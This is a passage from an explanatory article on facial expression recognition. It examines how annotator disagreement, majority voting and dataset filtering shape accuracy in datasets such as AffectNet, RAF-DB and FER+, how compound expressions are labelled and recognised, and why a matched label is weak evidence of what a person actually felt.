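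These results don't show the error rate in AffectNet as a whole, because a trained annotator had picked the 800 images for being confusing, which would favour pictures whose labels looked wrong. Cultural differences may also have contributed to the disagreement, since the new participants came from Korea University and the original annotators from Denver. Still, the study found a sizeable group of images on which a program that gave the most popular answer would usually be marked wrong.

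### What voting does to the ceiling

Labels are easier to predict when several people label each image and the most common answer is used. If 70 percent of annotators again favour one of two labels, the majority of five annotators will choose that label 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single annotator.

| Annotators who favour the label | Label from one annotator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 40 |
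|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 74% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The percentages in the last three columns are also the highest accuracy a program can reach on such images. Voting helps most when annotators clearly favour one label. With a 55 to 45 split, the label remains uncertain even with 40 annotators.

Majority voting leaves the disagreement among annotators unchanged, but it changes the task from predicting one person's label to predicting the label most people would choose. A program can score close to 100 percent on the second task even if a third of the annotators reject each answer.

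### Why RAF-DB allows scores above 90

*Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild* (Li, Deng and Du, 2017) describes how the RAF-DB dataset was labelled. After an hour of instruction, 315 students and university staff labelled each image about 40 times, producing 1.2 million labels in total. An algorithm started from the majority labels, estimated each annotator's reliability, gave the reliable ones more weight, and repeated these steps until the estimates settled. Li and colleagues kept the labels of 285 annotators.

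With that many votes, the winning label would rarely change if another 40 people voted. But how the images were then sorted may matter just as much. Li and colleagues treated a label as valid for an image if its weighted share of the votes was above one seventh (about 14 percent), the average for the seven classes. Only images with a single valid label entered the basic seven-class set. A face with 90 percent of the votes for happiness and 10 percent for surprise was therefore included, while one with an 80 to 20 split was left out because it had two valid labels.

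The basic set holds only about half of RAF-DB's images, and the compound set holds about 4,000 others, which leaves roughly 10,000 in neither. The familiar score of 92 percent on RAF-DB therefore comes from the half of the collection on which people largely agreed, while AffectNet's validation set is not filtered by agreement. DFEW's standard test also leaves out the clips on which too few annotators agreed. Testing programs on all of RAF-DB's images and reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement would be more informative.

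### New labels for the same faces

FER-2013 offers a better test of voting because researchers relabelled its images. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues describe the work in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016). To save money, they first stopped labelling each image as soon as two people agreed on it, but the labels weren't good enough. They then had ten online workers label every image with one of eight emotions, and named the result FER+.

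They also checked how many workers each image needed, using 10,000 of the images and treating the majority label from all ten workers as correct. The majority label from three workers matched it 46 percent of the time. This rose to 67 percent with five workers and above 80 percent with seven. The smaller groups appear to be subsets of the ten, so these figures probably overstate how well a separate group would match.

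Scores were much higher with the new labels. Kim and Wallraven cite accuracies of 70.22 percent on FER-2013 and 89.75 percent on FER+, but the two figures come from different programs. A more cautious comparison uses the network that Barsoum and colleagues trained in 2016, which scored about 85 percent on FER+. The best result with the old labels under the standard set-up is still 74 percent. Voting therefore seems to have added at least ten points, although the pictures were no better.

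The gain was mostly in the common emotions. The network recognised 94 percent of the happy faces and 90 percent of the neutral ones, but only 52 percent of the frightened faces, 26 percent of the disgusted ones and 4 percent of the contemptuous ones. It classified more than half of the contemptuous faces as neutral. Its accuracy was 63 percent with all eight classes weighted equally. Barsoum and colleagues attribute the poor results for disgust and contempt to a shortage of examples, which relabelling can't fix.

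They put the usual price of a label at one or two US cents. At that rate, ten labels per image would cost about $3,600 to $7,200 for FER-2013's 35,887 images and $45,000 to $90,000 for AffectNet's 450,000 annotated images. The AffectNet cost would be substantial for a university group but small compared with the budgets of companies that sell this software.

### Estimating a ceiling from a few labels

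With several labels per image, one could estimate the ceiling on accuracy by taking the largest share of votes for each image and averaging. With only a few labels, this overstates how much people agree. Suppose annotators really split 60 to 40 between two emotions on every image, and three of them label each one. All three agree on 28 percent of the images, so the largest share there is 100 percent, and on the rest it is two thirds. The average is 76 percent, although no program can match a new annotator more than 60 percent of the time.

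Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, proposes a method that corrects for this by using patterns from the whole collection, such as which emotions people often confuse, to adjust the estimate for items with few labels. It also estimates the ceiling from one group of annotators and scores the program against another, so that one person's mistakes don't affect both figures. Finally, it estimates how many labels are careless mistakes, since these can look like real ambiguity.

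Inoshita tested the method on written text, not faces. The main collection was GoEmotions, which averages 3.4 annotators per text, and the others covered emotion, offensiveness and irony. With seven emotion classes, the estimated share of GoEmotions labels that no program could predict was 26 percent by the simplest method and 39 percent by a method that corrects strongly for small samples. Adjusting for careless labels lowered the simplest method's estimate to 20 percent. The program under study had an error rate of 39 percent, so depending on the estimate used, it was either close to the best possible accuracy or had plenty of room for improvement.

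Across all the methods, the estimated share of the program's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38 to 103 percent. A share above 100 percent is impossible, so either the ceiling estimate was too low or something else had gone wrong. The only claim Inoshita considers safe is that at least about 33 percent of the errors were unavoidable. That figure applies to GoEmotions and can't be carried over to photographs of faces.

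Two of the paper's warnings do apply to faces. The first, which also follows from the derivation above, is that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on accuracy. A program that scores 65 percent on a collection where people agree 61 percent of the time hasn't become better than people at reading faces. The second is that some disagreement is error, so treating all of it as ambiguity in the face makes the task look more hopeless than it is.

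The range of 60.7 to 77.9 percent avoids the small-sample problem, because two labels per image are enough to estimate agreement without bias, but it is 17 points wide. Labellers' careless mistakes affect this range, but they also affect the validation labels, and a program can't predict random mistakes. Better annotation could raise the accuracy ceiling by removing these mistakes, but it wouldn't make ambiguous faces clear.

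### Training on the spread of opinion

A program can also learn from the disagreement. If six of ten annotators said "happy" and four said "surprised", the cross-entropy loss can use the shares 0.6 and 0.4 as its target instead of a single label.

Barsoum and colleagues trained the same network on FER+ in four ways, five times each. Training on the majority label gave an average accuracy of 83.9 percent, and training on the share of votes each emotion received gave 84.7 percent. Drawing a new label at random from the votes each time an image came up in training gave 85.0 percent. Accepting any emotion with more than 30 percent of the votes gave 84.0 percent.

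The gain of about one point is statistically reliable but small compared with the effect of relabelling. The test may understate the benefit, because it counted only the majority label as correct and gave no credit for predicting the minority's share of the votes. Most datasets don't supply the vote shares this kind of training needs (Chen, 2020, *Label Distribution Learning on Auxiliary Label Space Graphs*).

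Fard, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *AffectNet+*, tried to fill this gap for AffectNet without hiring more annotators. They trained a separate set of networks for each of the eight classes on images that at least two people had labelled. Some networks learned only whether the class was present, and others also learned which facial movements normally go with it. The researchers averaged the outputs to produce "soft labels", scores that estimate how likely each expression is to be present. The eight scores are independent, so a face can score highly for both fear and surprise.

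The soft labels were also used to sort the images by difficulty. An image was "easy" if its highest score matched the original human label, "challenging" if the human label came second or third, and "difficult" if it came lower. Of the training images, 68 percent were easy, 20 percent challenging and 13 percent difficult. Among happy faces 86 percent were easy, compared with 13 percent of contemptuous ones. A standard network trained and tested within each group scored 85.9 percent on the easy images, 51.6 percent on the challenging ones and 34.3 percent on the difficult ones. Some of this difference is circular, because the easy images are by definition those on which other networks agreed with the annotator.

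Six students then judged the labels of the 4,000 validation images. They preferred the soft label as a description in 65 percent of cases and the single label in 22 percent. On average, students gave the same answer 80 percent of the time when asked a question again, and agreed with another student 69 percent of the time. So the same person can also give inconsistent answers, at least when comparing descriptions of a face.

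This is reasonable evidence that a set of scores describes many faces better than one word. But the soft labels are a program's estimate of human opinion, not a count of votes, and they can repeat the mistakes of the networks that produced them. The paper also scores its soft-label program by the size of its prediction errors, which can't be compared with the accuracy of the program trained on single labels, so it doesn't settle whether soft labels make recognition more accurate.

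### Combining collections with inconsistent labels

More training data normally helps, but not if its labellers had different habits. Zeng (2018), in *Facial Expression Recognition*, found that a program trained on both AffectNet and RAF-DB did worse on RAF-DB's test images than one trained on RAF-DB alone. On posed expressions, the program trained on both did worse than one trained only on AffectNet.

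Zeng's remedy first trains a separate network on each collection. Each network then labels the other collection's images, so every image has a human label and at least one predicted label, which often conflict. A final network learns to infer the hidden true label that best explains them. This can reduce the effect of one group's labelling habits, but it assumes that a true label exists, so the method has to choose one label even for a face on which people really are divided.

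For *Multi-Dimensional, Nuanced and Subjective*, people rated 1,000 web images for several expressions at once, each with its own intensity. Observers differed considerably in how they perceived some expressions, so the paper's model represents ambiguity separately from intensity. Vote shares alone don't distinguish the two, because a 60 to 40 split between happiness and surprise could mean that people disagree about the face or that most of them see both and have to pick one.

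### Predicting what a particular person sees

Majority voting treats minority labels as mistakes, but Larsen and colleagues argue that disagreement can reflect lasting differences between annotators. They point to programs that learn each annotator's habits separately. If such differences exist, knowing who labelled a face should make the label easier to predict.

In *PriorProbe*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) set out to measure the *priors* of 55 online participants, meaning how readily each person sees each of the seven expressions before looking at the evidence in a face. Each participant made 1,000 choices, sometimes between two emotion words for one face and sometimes between two computer-generated faces for one word. The answers determined which faces and words came next, which let the researchers separate a person's general tendency to say "angry" from their idea of what an angry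 face looks like.

To predict someone's answer, the researchers multiplied a recognition network's probability for each emotion by that person's prior for it. Suppose the network gives a face 0.24 for fear and 0.20 for surprise, and the viewer's prior for surprise is twice as high as for fear. The relative scores are then 0.40 for surprise and 0.24 for fear, so the predicted answer is surprise.

The participants then labelled 65 new photographs of celebrities, chosen because the network gave no emotion a probability of 0.25 or more. The network alone predicted 23.9 percent of their answers, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. Adding the personal priors raised this to 37.1 percent and improved the predictions for 49 of the 55 people. The priors alone, which reflect each person's habits, also predicted the answers to these photographs better than the network alone.

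The photographs were an extreme case, chosen to give the network almost no useful information. On the ordinary FER-2013 test, where the network is usually confident, adding the priors made no apparent difference to accuracy. The improvement is also in predicting what a viewer will say, which is a different aim from finding the label that most people would accept. Measuring the priors takes about an hour and a half per person, but the improvement is good evidence that some of the apparent noise in a dataset is consistent from one face to the next.

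## Why compound expressions are harder to recognise

Annotators disagree about some faces because those faces show two expressions at once. The main evidence that people combine expressions in a regular way comes from *Compound facial expressions of emotion* (Du, Tao and Martinez, 2014). The researchers photographed 230 volunteers, mostly college students, each making a neutral face, the six basic expressions and 15 compound ones. The 5,060 photographs became the CFEE dataset.

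PsyPost's *Computer maps 21 distinct emotional expressions* (2014) reports that the volunteers got a cue for each expression, such as "you just got some great unexpected news" for happily surprised. They also saw a photo of someone else making the face, according to The Conversation's *Happily disgusted*. Nobody told them which muscles to move, and they could practise in front of a mirror. The researchers then coded the action units in each volunteer's photographs and treated a movement as typical of an expression if more than 70 percent of people used it.

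People made the compound faces in very similar ways, though some of the similarity may be imitation, since they had just seen an example. In a follow-up paper, Du and Martinez (2015) looked for spontaneous compound expressions on the web and found the same movements as in the laboratory. But they coded a face only after one of them had judged that it appeared to show a compound emotion, which makes a match likely. *Visual Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Martinez, 2017) reports a later analysis that used software to detect movements in a million web images, and found the typical compound combinations at least as often as the six basic ones. This is better evidence that the combinations occur outside the laboratory, but it doesn't establish what the people in the pictures were expressing.

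### "Happily surprised", movement by movement

The table shows which movements Martinez lists for the two basic expressions, and how many volunteers used each movement when they posed the compound expression.

| Movement | Happiness | Surprise | Happily surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU1, inner brows rise | no | yes | 95% |
| AU2, outer brows rise | no | yes | 93% |
| AU12, lip corners pull up | yes | no | 100% |
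| AU25, lips part | yes | yes | 100% |
| AU26, jaw drops | no | yes | often, but not above 70% |

A happily surprised face combines the raised brows of surprise with the smile of happiness. These movements are easy to combine because a typical happy face doesn't move the brows. Both emotions part the lips (AU25), so that movement doesn't help distinguish them. The two expressions conflict only in the lower part of the mouth, where a broad smile stretches the lips sideways and a dropped jaw stretches them downwards. This may be why the jaw drop is less consistent than the other movements.

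PsyPost describes the happily surprised expression as having the wide-open eyes of surprise (AU5) and the raised cheeks of happiness (AU6). Neither movement passed the 70 percent threshold, so a program that required them would miss many happily surprised faces.

### Movements that cancel each other

Sadness and anger are harder to combine. A typical sad face has AU1 (raised inner brows), AU4 (lowered brows) and AU15 (lip corners pulled down), and a typical angry face has AU4, AU7 (tightened eyelids) and AU24 (lips pressed together). AU1 and AU4 change the distance between brows and mouth in opposite directions, and so do AU15 and AU24. When the volunteers posed "sadly angry", 97 percent used AU4 and 83 percent used AU15, and no other movement was typical.

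Both of those movements already belong to sadness. On this list, a sadly angry face differs from a sad one mainly in lacking the raised inner brows, so a program has to detect the anger from their absence. An angrily surprised face loses even more of one component, because the lowered brows of anger replace the raised brows that usually make surprise easy to recognise, leaving only the open mouth and dropped jaw.

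Du and Martinez write that every compound has a unique expression, but their own list of typical movements contains some very close matches:

| Compound expressions | Typical movements | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sadly disgusted, appalled, hatred | AU4, AU10 (raised upper lip) | none |
| Fearfully surprised, awed | AU1, AU2, AU5, AU25 | fearfully surprised adds AU20 (stretched lips) |
| Sadly fearful, fearfully angry | AU4, AU20, AU25 | sadly fearful adds AU1 |
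| Happily fearful, happily surprised | AU1, AU2, AU12, AU25 | happily fearful adds AU26 |

Less common movements and the strength of each movement help to separate the expressions in the first row. The happily fearful face adds only the jaw drop, which many happily surprised people make too. That pattern is also based on 20 photographs, compared with 230 for each of the original compounds.

The 2014 team used a computational model to show that most of the categories could be told apart visually. Du and Martinez reported that their system was more than 75 percent accurate, better than untrained people. That figure may overstate accuracy on compound expressions, because seven of CFEE's 22 classes are basic or neutral. If a program recognised 95 percent of those and 66 percent of the 15 compound ones, its overall accuracy would be 75 percent.

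### Four sources of a split label

Suppose 40 annotators label a woman's face, 20 as "happy" and 20 as "surprised". At least four situations could produce this result.

A person may make a blend of movements, such as raising the brows and smiling at the same instant. Everyone labelling the expression sees both, but the form accepts only one answer. *Video of Compound Affect*, a 2021 collection of recordings, contains very clear blends because the person posing deliberately showed one emotion in the upper half of the face and another in the lower half.

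If the annotators watched a film clip, they may have seen a quick succession of expressions. For example, a person might look surprised for a second and then smile, and some annotators would label the beginning while others would label the end. A still from the moment of change could look like a blend. Timing alone doesn't show whether a clip contains one expression or several, because the movements of a single expression need not coincide. In *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024) found that the movements signalling which emotion a face shows have different timing from those signalling how strong it is.

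A person may have mixed feelings that their face shows only in part. Du and Martinez give the example of parents who are proud and sad when a child leaves for college. Such a parent might only smile. Annotators who notice the packed suitcases may choose "sad", while those who look only at the mouth choose "happy".

Annotators may also disagree about what to call a single expression. For example, half of them may be sure that an open-mouthed look is delight and the other half that it is surprise, while none of them sees a mixture.

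The vote can't distinguish a face that every annotator sees as a blend of happiness and surprise from one that half are certain is happy and half are certain is surprised. Let qᵢ be the probability that annotator i answers "happy", with "surprised" as the only other choice. With many annotators, the share of votes for "happy" is close to the average of all the qᵢ. If everyone sees a blend and picks one of the two emotions at random, every qᵢ is 0.5. If the annotators are certain but evenly split, half of the qᵢ are 1 and the rest are 0. In both cases, the average is 0.5 and two randomly chosen annotators agree half the time.

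Asking the same annotators again would help distinguish the blend from the firm disagreement. An annotator who chooses one of the two labels with probability qᵢ gives the same answer twice with probability qᵢ² + (1 − qᵢ)², which is 50 percent for the blend and 100 percent for the firm disagreement. In general, annotators agree with themselves more often than with each other by twice the variance of the qᵢ. Most datasets don't contain repeated answers, and even repeated answers would leave some doubt, because annotators also change their answers when they are guessing about a vague face. To resolve that doubt, researchers would need to let annotators answer "both" or "neither", code the facial movements frame by frame, and ask the woman what she felt.

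### What a compound label means in each dataset

The main collections assign compound labels in such different ways that a "happily surprised" face in one might not qualify in another.

| Dataset | Material | What determines the compound label |
|---|---|---|
| CFEE | 5,060 posed photographs | the expression the person was asked to make |
| RAF-DB compound set | 3,954 web photographs | the two emotions that got enough votes |
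| EmotioNet | about a million web images | the action units that software detected |
| C-EXPR-DB | 400 YouTube videos | experts' choice of a compound name for each frame |

Split votes affect RAF-DB the most. Each annotator chose a single emotion, so a face with two emotions above the one-seventh threshold could enter the compound set even if nobody saw a compound expression. Some of these faces are probably clear blends, and others single expressions that people name differently.

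The boundary between the basic and compound sets is also unstable. If 80 percent of people would call a face happy and 20 percent surprised, a new group of 40 annotators would cast five or fewer votes for surprise about 16 percent of the time, ignoring the extra weight that RAF-DB gives to reliable annotators. Five votes is less than a seventh of the 40, so the same photograph would then count as simply happy.

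EmotioNet's labels are based on the facial movements that software detects, which avoids disagreement about emotion words but means that the software's mistakes can lead to wrong labels. Benitez-Quiroz, Srinivasan and Martinez (2016) report over 78,000 images of anger and about 76,000 of "sadly disgusted" in *EmotioNet*. A person who lowers their brow in concentration and raises their upper lip while speaking could presumably be labelled "sadly disgusted".

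*Multi-Label Compound Expression Recognition* (Kollias, 2023) introduced C-EXPR-DB, a database of videos found by searching for phrases such as "joyful surprise". Seven experts labelled each frame with one of 12 compound expressions or "other". They used the sound, situation, posture and gestures as well as the face, so their labels may describe a feeling they inferred and not only what the face displays. For each expert, Kollias then removed the frames where the compound label didn't fit that expert's own ratings of valence and arousal. This catches careless answers but may also remove the more unusual faces.

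Some names for compound expressions also vary in meaning between papers. Du and Martinez define "awed" as wonder, or surprise, with some fear. *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (2025) uses the same photographs but describes awe as intense joy blended with fear.

### Many classes and few examples

Six basic emotions can form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. CFEE includes 12 of them, plus appalled, hatred and awed, which are variants of those pairs. Du and Martinez later added happily sad and happily fearful, so only happily angry is missing. If it matters which emotion dominates, there are 30 pairs. The laboratory collection iCV-MEFED makes this distinction and has 50 classes, including neutral.

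Grading the intensity of each emotion on a five-point scale turns 15 pairs into 375 combinations. Some faces may also combine three emotions, such as happiness, fear and surprise on a fairground ride. Few datasets attempt this much detail. In their paper on AffectNet+, Fard and colleagues reviewed the compound expression datasets and found none that recorded the intensity of each emotion.

Compound expressions have few labelled examples, even before intensity is considered. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that RAF-DB's compound set is usually divided into 3,162 training and 792 test images across 11 classes. Each class therefore has an average of 287 training images, compared with 1,753 in the basic set. The compound set has no class for "fearfully disgusted", the twelfth pair in CFEE. The average class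 has 72 test images, and in a class with only 20, one more correct answer raises recall by five percentage points.

Video supplies many frames but far fewer independent examples, because neighbouring frames show the same person with nearly the same expression. C-EXPR-DB has almost 200,000 frames, and the number per label ranges from 8,878 for "sadly angry" to 24,915 for "happily surprised".

### Three ways to produce a compound label

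The simplest design treats each compound expression as a separate class. A network with 12 outputs can then use softmax and cross-entropy as it would for basic emotions. But this treats "happily surprised" and "happily disgusted" as unrelated alternatives, although everyone who posed either one smiled. What the network learns about raised brows in one surprise compound also helps it recognise another only if it learns the connection during training.

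A multi-label design has one output for each of the six basic emotions and names the pair with the highest values. There are two common versions. One makes six separate yes-or-no decisions. C-EXPR-NET, the network that Kollias built for C-EXPR-DB, keeps softmax but trains on a target of 0.5 for each of the two emotions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output p is from the target y:

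KL = Σ yₖ ln(yₖ / pₖ)

If the network gives a happily surprised face 0.5 for happiness, 0.3 for surprise and 0.2 for the rest, the penalty is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.26. It falls to zero when both values reach 0.5. Training can also include ordinary photographs of happy or surprised faces, with a target of 1 for the single emotion shown, which eases the shortage of examples.

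A target of 0.5 for happiness and 0.5 for surprise can mean that both emotions are visible or, if the developer trained on vote shares, that annotators split evenly between them. The output would then be the same in both cases. Separate yes-or-no outputs could represent a face showing both emotions as two values near 1, but only if the training labels recorded that both were present.

The third approach predicts action units as well as emotions. C-EXPR-NET has a second branch for 17 action units, and it keeps the two branches consistent by deriving expected action units from the emotion probabilities. For example, the expected value of AU12 equals the probability of happiness. This rule is crude for blends, because a perfect answer for a happily surprised face gives happiness a probability of 0.5, so AU12 also gets 0.5, although all 230 volunteers used that movement. The rule does give the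 correct value of 1 for AU25, which belongs to both emotions.

Kollias tested the designs by adding one part at a time to the same basic network, ResNet-50. The scores are mean class accuracy for RAF-DB's compound set and F1 for C-EXPR-DB.

| Design | RAF-DB | C-EXPR-DB |
|---|---|---|
| One class per pair | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Six yes-or-no outputs | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Six outputs sharing a total of 1 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
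| + photographs of basic expressions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| + action units | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| + consistency between the branches (C-EXPR-NET) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Switching from pair classes to the shared total gained eight points on RAF-DB without new images. Switching to yes-or-no outputs gained only two, so most of the improvement came from building in the assumption that a face shows exactly two emotions in equal parts. That assumption always holds for the labels in these tests, but a program in everyday use would also have to determine whether a face shows one emotion, two or none.

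Action units added another five to seven points, even on RAF-DB, where software supplied the movement labels. Other teams found similar benefits. *AU-Expression Knowledge Constrained Representation Learning for Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) reports a 6.5 percent improvement over the previous best average accuracy on the same compound set.

Kollias also trained C-EXPR-NET on RAF-DB's compound faces alone and tested it on the six basic expressions. It reached a mean class accuracy of 71.4 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The network could evidently separate the components of many compound expressions, which supports the view that these expressions are built from recognisable parts.

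### The competitions

In the 2017 EmotioNet challenge, programs had to sort web images into 16 basic and compound emotion categories. The organisers concluded that the algorithms of the time could not do this reliably.

The ABAW organisers added a compound expression track in 2024. *The 6th Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild (ABAW) Competition* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of seven compound expressions on 56 videos from C-EXPR-DB, about 26,500 frames. The teams got no labels for these videos and had to train on other data. Of 40 registered teams, only five made valid submissions. Netease Fuxi AI Lab won with a macro F1 of 0.553, and HSEmotion came second with 0.271. The fifth-placed team scored 0.185, not much better than the roughly 0.14 expected from guessing.

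*Learning Transferable Compound Expressions from Masked AutoEncoder Pretraining* (Qiu, 2024) describes a leading entry. After masked-autoencoder pre-training on faces, the network learned to detect action units. It then predicted the probability of each basic emotion, and a final step combined these into pairs, so the network didn't have to learn compound classes or need a large compound dataset.

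Later editions again used 56 unlabelled videos and the same seven classes. *Compound Expression Recognition via Curriculum Learning* describes an entry that learned single expressions before combinations. *Zero-Shot Multimodal Compound Expression Recognition Approach* (Ryumina, Dolgushin and Karpov, 2025) describes a system that combines facial information with sound, text and a language model's description of the scene. Such a system may well guess the right pair more often, but it relies partly on information other than the face.

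For *Textualized and Feature-based Models for Compound Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Wild* (2024), two psychology-trained experts made their own labels for the 56 videos, dividing them into segments with one compound emotion each. This makes training easier, but a segment labelled "happily surprised" may contain either a blend of happiness and surprise or a surprised look that turns into a smile.

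### Is "below 70 percent" a fair summary?

For everyday images, the summary is fair. On posed photographs, some programs do better.

| Test | Classes | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB compound set, web photographs | 11 | mean class accuracy | 55.3% |
| RAF-CE, everyday images | 14 | accuracy | 55.23% |
| C-EXPR-DB, online video | 12 compound, plus "other" | F1 | 60.0% |
| ABAW 2024, online video | 7 | macro F1 | 55.3% |
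| Posed images, five-shot | varies | accuracy | 73.79% |

All the results except the ABAW one appear in the 2026 survey by Georgiou and colleagues. The first and third are C-EXPR-NET's, and the original paper gives higher scores for both. Training first on C-EXPR-DB raised the RAF-DB score to 60.1 percent, and adding sound raised the C-EXPR-DB score to 63 percent. RAF-CE is a newer collection of everyday compound expressions, and its developers also combined expression recognition with action units.

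A score of 73.79 percent in a five-shot test, where a program gets only five labelled examples of each new class, is less remarkable than it may sound. Tests of this kind usually offer only a few classes at a time, often five, so guessing right is much easier than with 11 or 14. The faces are also posed against a plain background.

Networks trained in the ordinary way on CFEE's posed photographs haven't always passed 70 percent accuracy. *High Semantic Features for the Continual Learning of Complex Emotions* (2025) lists accuracies of 52, 57 and 66 percent for three such networks published between 2021 and 2023. In a separate comparison, it lists 74 percent for a method based on knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another, and 85 percent for one based on active learning, in which the program selects which examples people should label. The 2014 team's system was also more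 accurate than those three networks, possibly partly because the researchers had carefully marked facial landmarks in the photographs, which gave their model cleaner measurements than a network gets from pixels.

Whether a result falls above or below 70 percent can depend on the choice of measure. In *Automated recognition of complex categorical emotions from facial expressions and head motions*, Adams and Robinson sorted 181 acted videos into 18 complex emotions. Their program had an F1 of 0.33 and an accuracy of 0.47, but it scored 0.84 when choosing between two alternatives.

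Compound scores are also difficult to compare with basic ones. In the 2024 ABAW competition, the two tracks used different videos and numbers of classes, and the compound track had no "other" class. HSEmotion scored 0.341 on the ordinary eight-class expression test and 0.271 on compound expressions, as one would expect if compounds are harder. But Netease Fuxi scored higher on compounds (0.553) than on the ordinary test (0.501).

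The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from RAF-DB, where C-EXPR-NET was tested on basic and compound expressions using the same measure and photographs from the same source. Its mean class accuracy was 85.2 percent on the six basic expressions and 55.3 percent on the 11 compound ones. Some of the 30-point gap arises because the compound set has nearly twice as many classes and far fewer training images for each. How the images were selected probably accounts for more of it, since the basic set consists of faces on which people mostly agreed and the compound set consists of faces on which their votes were split.

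## What a correct label says about a person's feelings

A program can match the annotators' label for every photograph and still be wrong about how the people in the photographs felt. The annotators of AffectNet and RAF-DB never met those people, and nobody asked the people how they felt. If a woman smiles for a photographer while dreading a party, "happiness" is still the correct label. A perfect score on RAF-DB would mean only that a program could predict how a group of students and university staff would label a face.

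Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) point out in *The emotion–facial expression link* that the developers of several recognition tools assumed that expressions match feelings, which psychologists still debate. High agreement among observers shows only what people take a scowl to mean, so it doesn't settle the debate. To learn how often angry people scowl, researchers have to watch people while they are angry.

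### Reliability and specificity

The most thorough review of that evidence is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues. Aleix Martinez, who ran the studies of compound expressions, was one of its five authors. Barrett and her colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to read a feeling from a face.

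Someone who sees a scowl and concludes that the person is angry is making a *reverse inference*, from an effect back to its cause. Experiments on expression usually measure how likely an angry person is to scowl. The user of a recognition program needs to know how likely a scowling person is to be angry, and that probability can be much lower.

Two quantities link these probabilities. *Reliability* is how often an emotion produces the expected expression, such as the share of angry moments in which people scowl. *Specificity* is how rarely the expression occurs without the emotion. If people scowl in 10 percent of the moments when they are not angry, the specificity of a scowl is 90 percent. Concentration, confusion and bright sunlight can lower specificity by making people scowl when they are not angry.

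Barrett and colleagues also require that the pattern hold across studies and populations, and that there be good evidence that the person is in the emotional state. They grade reliability and specificity as strong from 70 percent, moderate from 40 and weak from 20, and treat anything lower as no support. These thresholds are conventions, which they adapted from research in which people choose emotion words for photographs, and a "strong" figure for reliability doesn't by itself make an inference safe.

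### Why a scowl can be weak evidence of anger

Suppose a program observes an office worker at 1,000 moments (the numbers here are invented). The worker is angry in 50 of them and scowls in 30 percent of those, which gives 15 angry scowls. In the other 950 moments, the worker scowls 10 percent of the time, usually while reading a spreadsheet, which adds 95 scowls. Anger accompanies 15 of the 110 scowls, so the probability that the worker is angry when scowling is about 14 percent.

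Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(angry | scowl) = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here r is the reliability (0.30), b is the base rate of anger (0.05), and f is the rate of scowling among people who are not angry (0.10), which is 1 minus the specificity. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

| Situation | r | f | b | P(angry given a scowl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
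| The worker always scowls when angry | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 34% |
| The worker seldom scowls without anger | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 61% |
| Heated argument | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 67% |

Even if the worker scowled every time they were angry, about two in three scowls would have another cause. Better specificity helps much more when the emotion is rare. In an argument, the same scowl is fairly good evidence of anger because anger is already likely.

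The absence of a scowl is very weak evidence that the worker isn't angry. The worker doesn't scowl in 890 of the original 1,000 moments and is angry in 35 of those 890, or 4 percent, compared with 5 percent of all 1,000.

So far the example assumes that the program detects every scowl. Suppose instead that it finds 80 percent of them and wrongly reports a scowl on 5 percent of other faces. When it reports a scowl, the worker is then angry about 10 percent of the time. Perfecting the program would raise this only to 14 percent, because the worker is not angry during most scowls.

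### What people's faces do during emotions

In a typical experiment on expression, participants see a film clip or picture chosen to evoke an emotion. Researchers record their faces, code the movements, and usually ask them what they felt. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combines such studies in three meta-analyses covering happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise.

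The first analysis included only studies that used the Facial Action Coding System to look for the full predicted expression. On average, that expression appeared in roughly 13 of 100 emotional episodes, a co-occurrence of 0.13. The second analysis also included partial expressions and other ways of measuring expressions, and the average rose to 0.23. The third compared the intensity of the reported emotion with the intensity of the predicted expression and found an average correlation of 0.30. Overall, the link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

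If the intensities of expression and feeling are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.30, a person whose expression is stronger than the median also has a stronger feeling than the median only about 60 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The results also varied a good deal between samples, so no single average describes every situation.

These figures all measure reliability. Most of the studies didn't report how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues list the specificity of spontaneous expressions as unknown. Without that number, nobody can replace the invented 10 percent in the office example with a measured one.

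The Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise and the skin wrinkles at the corners of the eyes, is not specific to happiness. People can produce it deliberately when they aren't happy, though many researchers have regarded it as a sign of genuine happiness. Barrett and colleagues also describe two field studies in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 judo fighters made a Duchenne smile just after winning a match. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Almost all of the winners were presumably happy, which would make differences in happiness a poor predictor, but it would also mean that most of the happy fighters didn't make a Duchenne smile.

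People who pose an emotion on request match the expected expressions much better than people who feel it. In a review of studies from several countries, Barrett and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement between posed and predicted faces for anger, fear and surprise. Programs trained on posed photographs may therefore learn what people believe an angry face looks like. Posed and spontaneous expressions can't be compared for people in small, remote societies, because the review found no study that had systematically measured their spontaneous facial movements during emotions.

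### How researchers decide what someone felt

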